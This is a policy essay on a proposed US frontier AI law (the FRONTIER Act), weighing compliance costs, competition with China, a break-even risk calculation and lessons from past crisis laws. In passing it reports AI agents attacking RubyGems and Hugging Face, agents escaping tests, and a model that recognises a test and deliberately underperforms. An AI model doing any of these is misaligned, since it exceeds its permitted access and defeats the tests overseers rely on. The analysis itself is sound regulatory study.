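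*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from Europe, that complying with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. It also cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 percent estimate dates from 2021, three years before the Act became law, and neither figure is specific to frontier models, so there is almost no evidence for applying the 17 percent figure to a frontier developer's budget.

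There seems to be no sound estimate of what the FRONTIER Act as a whole would cost. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a committee approves it, and this bill is still in committee. The fees above leave out the costs that could matter most, such as building new safeguards, leaking trade secrets and delaying a release. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a 45-day emergency order would cost its developer $450 million, or 450 times the price of a $1 million audit. Cost is therefore a stronger objection to emergency orders than to audits.

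### Whether a slowdown would help China

Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Some Democrats agree. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, from his office, Representative Sam Liccardo of California writes that slowing innovation will ensure that "China writes the rules for the next century".

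Dario Amodei wants slower AI development but accepts that competition with China is a serious problem. He called it the "toughest dilemma" and said that without it companies could take much more time (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026*, 2026). Ro Khanna answers that winning an AI war would be like winning a nuclear war, a catastrophe for everyone. He wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies asking them to slow down too, but none had replied by 20 September (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026*, 2026). Khanna may be right about the danger, but the companies' silence gives Congress no reason to expect them to slow down voluntarily.

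A better reply is that many safety duties would not slow anyone down much. The bureau's 333 hours amount to about eight weeks of one employee's time, which would hardly delay a training run. A long pause could use up much of the American lead, but that is an objection to slowing down, not to writing rules hastily. If an American pause would let China take the lead, a carefully drafted one in 2030 could too.

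### Whether existing law already covers the harms

Chisholm mainly argues that AI is not exempt from the law. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, and people can sue a negligent developer. He cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. He argues that judges learn from real disputes, whereas legislators drafting a new statute have to imagine them.

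Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, holds a similar view, although OpenAI's agents attacked his company. According to Townhall, he told Politico that he was not sure "we need to reinvent the wheel", because the legal system for cyberattacks already works well. He wants officials to enforce that law and adapt it to AI. The attack makes his opinion worth hearing, but his company also depends on open models and could lose business if new rules restricted them. Wimbish and Dayen likewise ask why anyone should panic when existing laws are available.

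Existing law works best when the harm is small enough to repair and the victim knows who caused it. An airline can refund a customer, but no developer could pay for the damage from a major epidemic. The computer-crime statute is also poorly suited to accidents.

Existing law also does little to reveal incidents. Wimbish and Dayen mention a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. The report appeared in September, about four months after the RubyGems attack. Laws against hacking, however well enforced, would not have required OpenAI to warn federal officials in the meantime.

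Chisholm would accept a new rule if lawmakers identify a specific threat, explain what existing law cannot do about it and keep the rule no broader than necessary. A narrow duty to report loss of control would probably meet all three conditions, but a general pause would be hard to justify under the third.

### A break-even calculation

A calculation with invented figures shows how much risk would justify acting early. Suppose a hasty law would cost $20 billion more than a later, better-informed one. The feared disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, and the early law would prevent a tenth of that harm. The inequality used to weigh the case for urgency applies here too, with C now standing for the extra cost of acting early. Acting early pays if

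p > C / (r × L) = $20 billion / (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 20 percent.

Waiting is therefore the right choice for someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent, but not for someone who thinks it is 30 percent. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Change from the example | Acting early pays if the chance during the wait exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 20 percent |
| The hasty law costs only $2 billion more | 2 percent |
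| The hasty law costs $200 billion more | No possible chance is high enough |
| The law prevents half of the loss | 4 percent |
| The law prevents 1 percent of the loss | No possible chance is high enough |
| The disaster would do $13 trillion of harm | 1.5 percent |
| The disaster would do $100 billion of harm | No possible chance is high enough |

The longer Congress waits, the greater the chance of a disaster during the wait. If the chance is 5 percent a year, it is about 0.9 percent over two months and 9.8 percent over two years, and it takes more than four years to pass 20 percent. This is a fair argument for taking a few months to improve an expensive law, provided that Congress uses the time to learn something.

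A tenfold change in any input changes the result tenfold, so the most important disagreement is over the input with the widest range, the size of the loss. If the disaster is human extinction and each life counts for $13 million, the loss is about 100,000 times larger than in the example, and a chance of about 1 in 500,000 is enough to justify the early law. People who seriously fear extinction and people who fear a very bad cyberattack can agree on all the other figures and still reach opposite conclusions.

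For people who agree that a disaster would cause a $1 trillion loss, the cost of the law matters most, and Congress can change that cost by choosing a different measure. If 15 companies each paid Wan's highest estimate for reporting, a year of reports would cost about $12 million. Even if the reports prevented only 1 percent of the loss, requiring them a year early would be worth the money if the chance of the disaster that year were above about 0.12 percent. Doubts about whether a law works are harder to resolve, because an early law that gave officials false confidence in a bad test could make disaster more likely.

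### What the calculation leaves out

Converting deaths into dollars hides the fact that they are permanent. At $13 million a life, the formula treats about 77,000 deaths as equal to $1 trillion of damage to buildings, which a country can rebuild. Many people would reasonably pay more than the formula allows to prevent that many deaths. But deaths caused by delayed medical research would be just as permanent.

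The formula also doesn't account for who bears the costs and harms. A developer pays most of the cost of an audit, while most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on strangers.

The argument also depends on Congress passing a better law later. If the chance of that is only 50 percent, waiting could leave the country with no law, which makes an imperfect early law look better. Opponents of haste can answer that a bad first law might use up the political support needed for a good one.

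Finally, the calculation assumes that information will arrive while Congress waits, but some of it, such as how often agents escape from tests, may reach officials only if a law requires companies to report it.

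## What earlier crisis laws show about speed and later repair

Congress has often legislated in a hurry after a shock, and enough time has passed to see how some of those laws worked. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Yale law professor Romano (2005) argues that they tend to work badly. She calls legislating right after a scandal or crisis "a formula for poor public policymaking", at least for financial markets. Her examples include the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a 1921 law on grain futures that followed a collapse in farm prices, and the securities laws of the 1930s. In her view, the 1921 law and the 1930s laws didn't address the causes of the crises that led to them.

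### How to choose the cases

A fair test would start with crises rather than memorable laws. Laws that go wrong attract more attention than laws that work, so a list of memorable laws would contain mostly failures. A researcher could list every event since 1900 that killed at least 50 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, before looking at what Congress did next. For each event, she would record whether Congress passed a law, how long it took, and what the law cost and achieved.

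That list would include shocks that produced no law. Romano mentions the stock market crash of October 1987, the largest one-day fall up to then, after which Congress passed no major new regulation. The list would also include laws that passed slowly. Romano judges the securities laws of the 1930s harshly even though they followed long Senate hearings, so her examples suggest that crisis politics may matter more than speed. She acknowledged that nobody had examined the pattern systematically.

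The four laws below are well documented, but they are not a random sample. Even if four randomly chosen fast laws had all failed, the true failure rate among fast laws could plausibly be as low as 47 percent, because at that rate all four would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The cases are more useful for showing how fast laws go wrong and how Congress fixes them.

| Law | Shock | Signed | Days between | Main later changes |
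|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act | Michigan closes its banks, 14 February 1933 | 9 March 1933 | 23 | Deposit insurance from 1934; limits on emergency powers in 1977 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Renewals with changes in 2006 and 2015 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | 30 July 2002 | 240 | Looser audit rules in 2007; exemptions in 2010 and 2012 |
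| Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act | Mattel's recall of toys with lead paint, 2 August 2007 | 14 August 2008 | 378 | Amendments in August 2011 |

The time it took to enact a crisis law depends on which event the count starts from. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took only 35 days, counting from WorldCom's admission of accounting fraud on 25 June 2002.

### The Emergency Banking Act of 1933

Michigan's decision to close its banks frightened depositors in other states, who rushed to withdraw their money. Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933 and ordered every bank in the country to close from 6 March. While Herbert Hoover was still president, Treasury staff had prepared a bill to reopen them, as Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* explains. Congress received it on 9 March, with no time to print copies for members. The House passed it after no more than an hour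 of debate, the Senate followed by 7:30 that evening, and Roosevelt signed it the same night, according to HeinOnline's *A New Deal on Banking Reform* (2023).

The Act let officials reopen sound banks and take control of weak ones. It also let the Federal Reserve issue emergency currency and lend it to banks against a wide range of their assets. Silber (2009) argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that this amounted to complete deposit insurance, because a reopened bank could always get enough cash to pay its customers. Roosevelt promised the regional Federal Reserve Banks that he would ask Congress to cover any losses on these loans.

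The public withdrew $1.78 billion in the four weeks to 8 March and had returned $1.18 billion, about two-thirds of it, by the end of the month. When the stock exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index rose 15.34 percent. Silber tested whether that rise could have been chance. Prices normally varied by about 2.48 percent a day, so a typical random movement over the eight trading days since the last session would be 2.48 × √8, or about 7 percent. The actual rise was about twice that.

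The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore give the credit to Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation and a cheaper dollar. Wigmore also pointed out that officials had no standards for deciding which banks to reopen and little current information about them. His criticism of the inspections is persuasive, but people returned their cash to the banks within weeks, which fits Silber's explanation better. The Act did much less for customers of the 4,215 banks that were still closed on 12 April, which held nearly $4 billion in deposits.

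In June 1933, Congress replaced the informal guarantee with a law creating permanent federal deposit insurance, which began on 1 January 1934, within ten months of the Act, and at first covered up to $2,500 per account. Another part of the Act widened the president's economic powers under a wartime law of 1917, so that presidents could use them in peacetime emergencies with no end date. Congress took 44 years to restrict those powers, through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has since repealed the 1933 amendment and that the National Emergencies Act now regulates presidents' use of emergency powers. But Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, report doubts about whether the 1977 law's oversight provisions are strong enough.

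### The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001

The PATRIOT Act expanded the government's surveillance powers and made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information. The Senate passed it 98 to 1. Because some members worried about civil liberties, Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005.

A permanent section of the Patriot Act made it easier for the FBI to use national security letters, which require companies to hand over customer records without a judge's approval. FBI requests made through these letters rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 47,000 in 2005. When Congress renewed the Act in March 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the letters. In 2007, he reported that 17 of the 77 case files reviewed contained possible violations that the FBI had not reported. The required audit therefore caught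 a problem in a section that the Act's sunset clause did not cover.

Section 215, which did have an expiry date, let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court's approval. From 2006 the government used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the section unchanged in 2010 and 2011, while the program was still secret. Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed it in June 2013. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

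The section lapsed on 1 June 2015. A day later, President Obama signed a law that renewed it but ended the bulk collection. There is no comparable measure of what the rest of the PATRIOT Act achieved, partly because many relevant records are secret.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002

Enron, an energy company, collapsed after hiding debts and inflating profits. The House passed an accounting bill in April 2002, but the Senate acted only after the scandal at WorldCom, a telephone company. The final law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and write their standards. Section 404 required a company's auditor to report on the company's internal controls against fraud and error.

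Romano examined four other parts of the Act: a requirement for fully independent audit committees, a ban on many consulting services by auditors, a ban on company loans to executives, and a requirement that executives personally certify their company's accounts. She compared them with existing research and read the record of the debates. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found that full independence brought no improvement, one had inconsistent results, and five found a benefit. She considered three of those five unreliable because of their methods. The Senate had adopted the loan ban without debate. She concluded that members of Congress had ignored research available when they wrote the law, and that companies should be free to opt out of the four rules.

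Her article is better evidence about how Congress wrote these rules than about what the whole Act did. It deliberately excluded the new oversight board, and it appeared less than three years after the Act. Many of the studies also compared companies that had chosen different kinds of committee, so better-run companies might have chosen better committees. In a reply, *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) accepted that the drafting was uneven and the vetting incomplete, but argued that the Act appeared to have improved corporate governance. Brown also acknowledged that definitive data on costs and benefits did not yet exist.

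In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies. Like Romano, they found little evidence that auditors' consulting fees harmed financial reports. They are more favorable than Romano on audit committees, finding that most studies link committee independence to better reporting, although these links are mainly correlations.

| Question | Evidence in the review | Main weakness |
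|---|---|---|
| What did section 404 cost at first? | An average of $5.9 million for Fortune 1000 companies | Surveys relied on companies' own estimates |
| Did the cost fall? | By 15 to 40 percent in the second year, and by about 25 percent after the 2007 changes | Surveys used different samples |
| Did the Act reduce investment? | Small companies exempt from section 404 cut investment too, and the decline began by 1999 | The comparison says little about large companies |
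| Did controls improve? | Adverse auditors' reports fell from 16.9 percent in 2005 to 2.4 percent in 2010 | Companies often failed to report weaknesses |
| Did investors expect a benefit? | Studies of share prices disagree | Other news moved prices on the same days |

The Act's effects are hard to measure because it covered all large public companies at once, so researchers had no similar group to compare them with. But companies worth less than $75 million did not have to comply with section 404 at first. The best evidence comes from the economist Peter Iliev, who compared companies just above and just below that threshold. He found that compliance raised audit fees by 86 percent, or about $528,000 for an average company in his study. The companies above the threshold also reported their profits more cautiously. His method is sound, but his results may not apply to much larger companies.

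Coates and Srinivasan conclude that the research cannot show whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs, so both Romano's verdict on the law and the claims of its strongest defenders remain unproven. They do reject some of the critics' predictions. Shareholder lawsuits, for example, rose for two years but then fell back to their earlier level.

Most of the repair took place in section 404, where Congress had left the details to regulators. In 2007 the oversight board let auditors concentrate on the greatest risks and rely more on other people's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the requirement for small companies, until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. In 2012 Congress also gave most newly listed companies up to five years before they had to comply. The rules on audit committees and consulting, which Congress had written into the statute,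 hardly changed. The oversight board still faces opposition. An introduction to *A Decade after Sarbanes-Oxley* (2014) mentions later legislation in Congress to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC.

### The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008

Congress spent a year on the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, and the House passed the final version 424 to 1. The law limited lead and phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) in children's products and required independent laboratories to test them. Congress sensibly set each testing duty to begin 90 days after the Consumer Product Safety Commission published its requirements for accrediting the laboratories, but the limits took effect on fixed dates.

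| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2008 | Independent testing for lead paint becomes compulsory for newly made products |
| 10 February 2009 | The first limits on lead and phthalates take effect; the commission suspends many of the testing and certification duties for a year |
| 14 August 2009 | The lead limit falls from 600 to 300 parts per million |
| December 2009 | The commission extends the suspension of lead-content testing to February 2011 |
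| February 2011 | The commission extends it again, to the end of 2011 |
| 12 August 2011 | President Obama signs the correcting law |
| 14 August 2011 | The lead limit falls to 100 parts per million, for newly made products only |

The first limits applied to goods already in shops, so a toy that was legal when a store bought it could become illegal on the shelf. Libraries worried about old children's books, and makers of small motorcycles for children had to stop selling models with lead in their metal parts. The commission did not decide until August 2009 that materials such as untreated wood and most fabrics needed no lead test. Its suspensions, known as stays of enforcement, gave companies more time to arrange tests but did not lift the limits, and some retailers demanded test results anyway.

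The correcting law exempted ordinary books, most used goods and off-road vehicles, and offered relief to businesses that made small batches. The House approved it 421 to 2. The law came two days before the strictest lead limit took effect.

The Act may well have made toys safer. The commission counted 172 toy recalls in fiscal 2008 and 34 in fiscal 2011, and recalls over lead fell from 19 to 4. This is weak evidence that the Act caused the decline, since toy companies had their own reasons to change suppliers after the scandal. There appears to be no reliable estimate of the Act's total cost.

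Among these four laws, speed does not predict quality. The Banking Act, the fastest, did its immediate job well, relying on an existing central bank and a kind of emergency currency that had worked in 1914. The toy law, the slowest, caused the most obvious practical trouble. It imposed limits before the commission had decided which materials needed testing, much as the EU fixed dates for AI duties before the standards for them were ready.

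### Whether sunset clauses bring real review

Congress extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act without changes in 2010 and 2011, but in 2015 members debated it seriously and rewrote it. The main difference was that by 2015 they and the public knew how the government was using it. A sunset clause can force Congress to vote on a law, but members also need to know how the law is being used to review it properly.

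Texas has a permanent sunset staff that studies each state agency before its expiry date. The state has abolished about 40 agencies outright since the late 1970s. At the federal level, Romano warns that sunset reviews can give Congress too much work. She suggests a regulator could do the review instead and report to Congress on the academic research, although it would rarely recommend ending its own powers. An outside committee of academics, industry representatives and investors would be more objective.

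Routine renewal is especially likely when the official who holds a power can renew it alone. Presidents have extended the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The National Emergencies Act requires each chamber to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Congress held almost no votes on the question in the Act's first four decades. The FRONTIER Act's renewable stop orders carry a similar risk, though each renewal would need new findings.

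A useful law can also expire by accident. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew federal security rules for chemical plants, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate and the program lapsed. A 1908 law that authorized emergency currency for bank panics nearly expired too early. It was due to end on 30 June 1914, but Silber recounts that the Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 extended it by a year, and the Treasury used it in August 1914, when the First World War began.

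### Interim rules, staged duties and capability triggers

An interim final rule binds companies at once, and the agency takes comments afterward. An agency can issue one under the good-cause exception or when Congress tells it to. In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write interim rules for chemical plants, and the department published them the following April. But an agency may never return to an interim rule to revise it. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 on 77 major rules for which agencies had asked for comments only after issuing the final text. In 26 cases, the agency had neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule.

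Staged duties begin at different times for different companies. They protect small companies from early mistakes and can help researchers test whether a rule works, as Iliev's comparison did. Coates and Srinivasan recommend choosing at random which companies start first. They cite an SEC trial that suspended some limits on short selling for every third company in a ranked list of 3,000.

The same method would teach Congress less about frontier AI because there are so few developers. Suppose 14 companies each average one serious incident a year, and audits halve that rate. If seven companies started audits a year early, they would have about three or four incidents that year, compared with seven among the others. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

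A capability trigger imposes a duty on a developer when someone shows that a model can do a specified thing, such as break into a realistic test network without human help. Companies' own safety policies already work this way. In a statute, a trigger could spare developers of harmless models and cover a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss. But a developer could avoid the duty by not running the test, so a government tester would need access to the model and the authority to declare that it had met the trigger.

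### A combined AI statute

Congress could put these devices into one law, as in the following sketch, which again assumes that the president signs on 1 March 2027.

| Part | When it begins | How Congress or the agency can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and preservation of logs | At once | Interim rule within 30 days; final rule, with answers to comments, by 1 March 2028 |
| Power to stop a model | At once | Each order lasts at most 45 days unless renewed; the whole power ends on 1 March 2030 |
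| Audits against a standard | 180 days after the Commerce Department approves a standard on that subject | The department can approve a new edition; an interim standard applies from 1 September 2028 if none is ready |
| Containment duties | When a developer's or the government's test shows a listed capability | The department can revise the list by rule |
| Independent review | Report due on 1 September 2029 | Congress has six months to act before the stop power ends |

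The interim rule would define loss of control narrowly at first. It might cover any action a model takes on a computer that neither its developer nor its user had permission to access. The department could widen the definition after reading a year of reports.

Audits would begin subject by subject. If the department approved a standard for protecting model weights on 1 October 2027, Larkspur AI and other large developers would face audits on that subject from 29 March 2028. Standards for dangerous-capability tests would take longer, so the interim standard could set no pass mark and only require companies to disclose their test results.

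The stop power would use the FRONTIER Act's procedures, and a court would review the first order after two weeks. An outside committee would write the 2029 report. It would have access to every order and incident report, because if it saw only published orders, it might miss those that officials had threatened but never issued.

### Where the combined design could fail

A secretary who opposed the audits could undermine them by approving no standards and then publishing an interim standard with no real requirements. Congress could write a fallback into the statute. For example, auditors could check each company against its own safety framework until a standard existed, though a company with a weak framework would still pass.

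The stop power could expire just when officials needed it. Congress could adopt rules requiring a quick vote on renewal, but either chamber could later change its rules. Congress could instead make the power permanent and rely on the review, at the risk of repeating the mistake of 1933. For a power to shut down a company's main product, an accidental lapse is probably less dangerous than making the power permanent, since Congress could restore it in days if most members wanted to.

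Capability triggers would have all the faults of the tests they rely on. A model that recognized a test and deliberately underperformed would not trigger the legal duties meant for it, and a flawed benchmark could trigger those duties for a harmless model. Congress should therefore require incident reports from every frontier developer from the start, without making them depend on a capability trigger.

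Easy repair also gives lobbyists more chances to weaken the law. The main changes to section 404 all reduced what companies had to do, and some were probably justified. But companies know what a safety rule costs them, and the people who benefit from it often do not realize that they do. An AI statute that lets officials relax a duty should also let them tighten it by the same procedure. The FRONTIER Act does not do this for its size thresholds.
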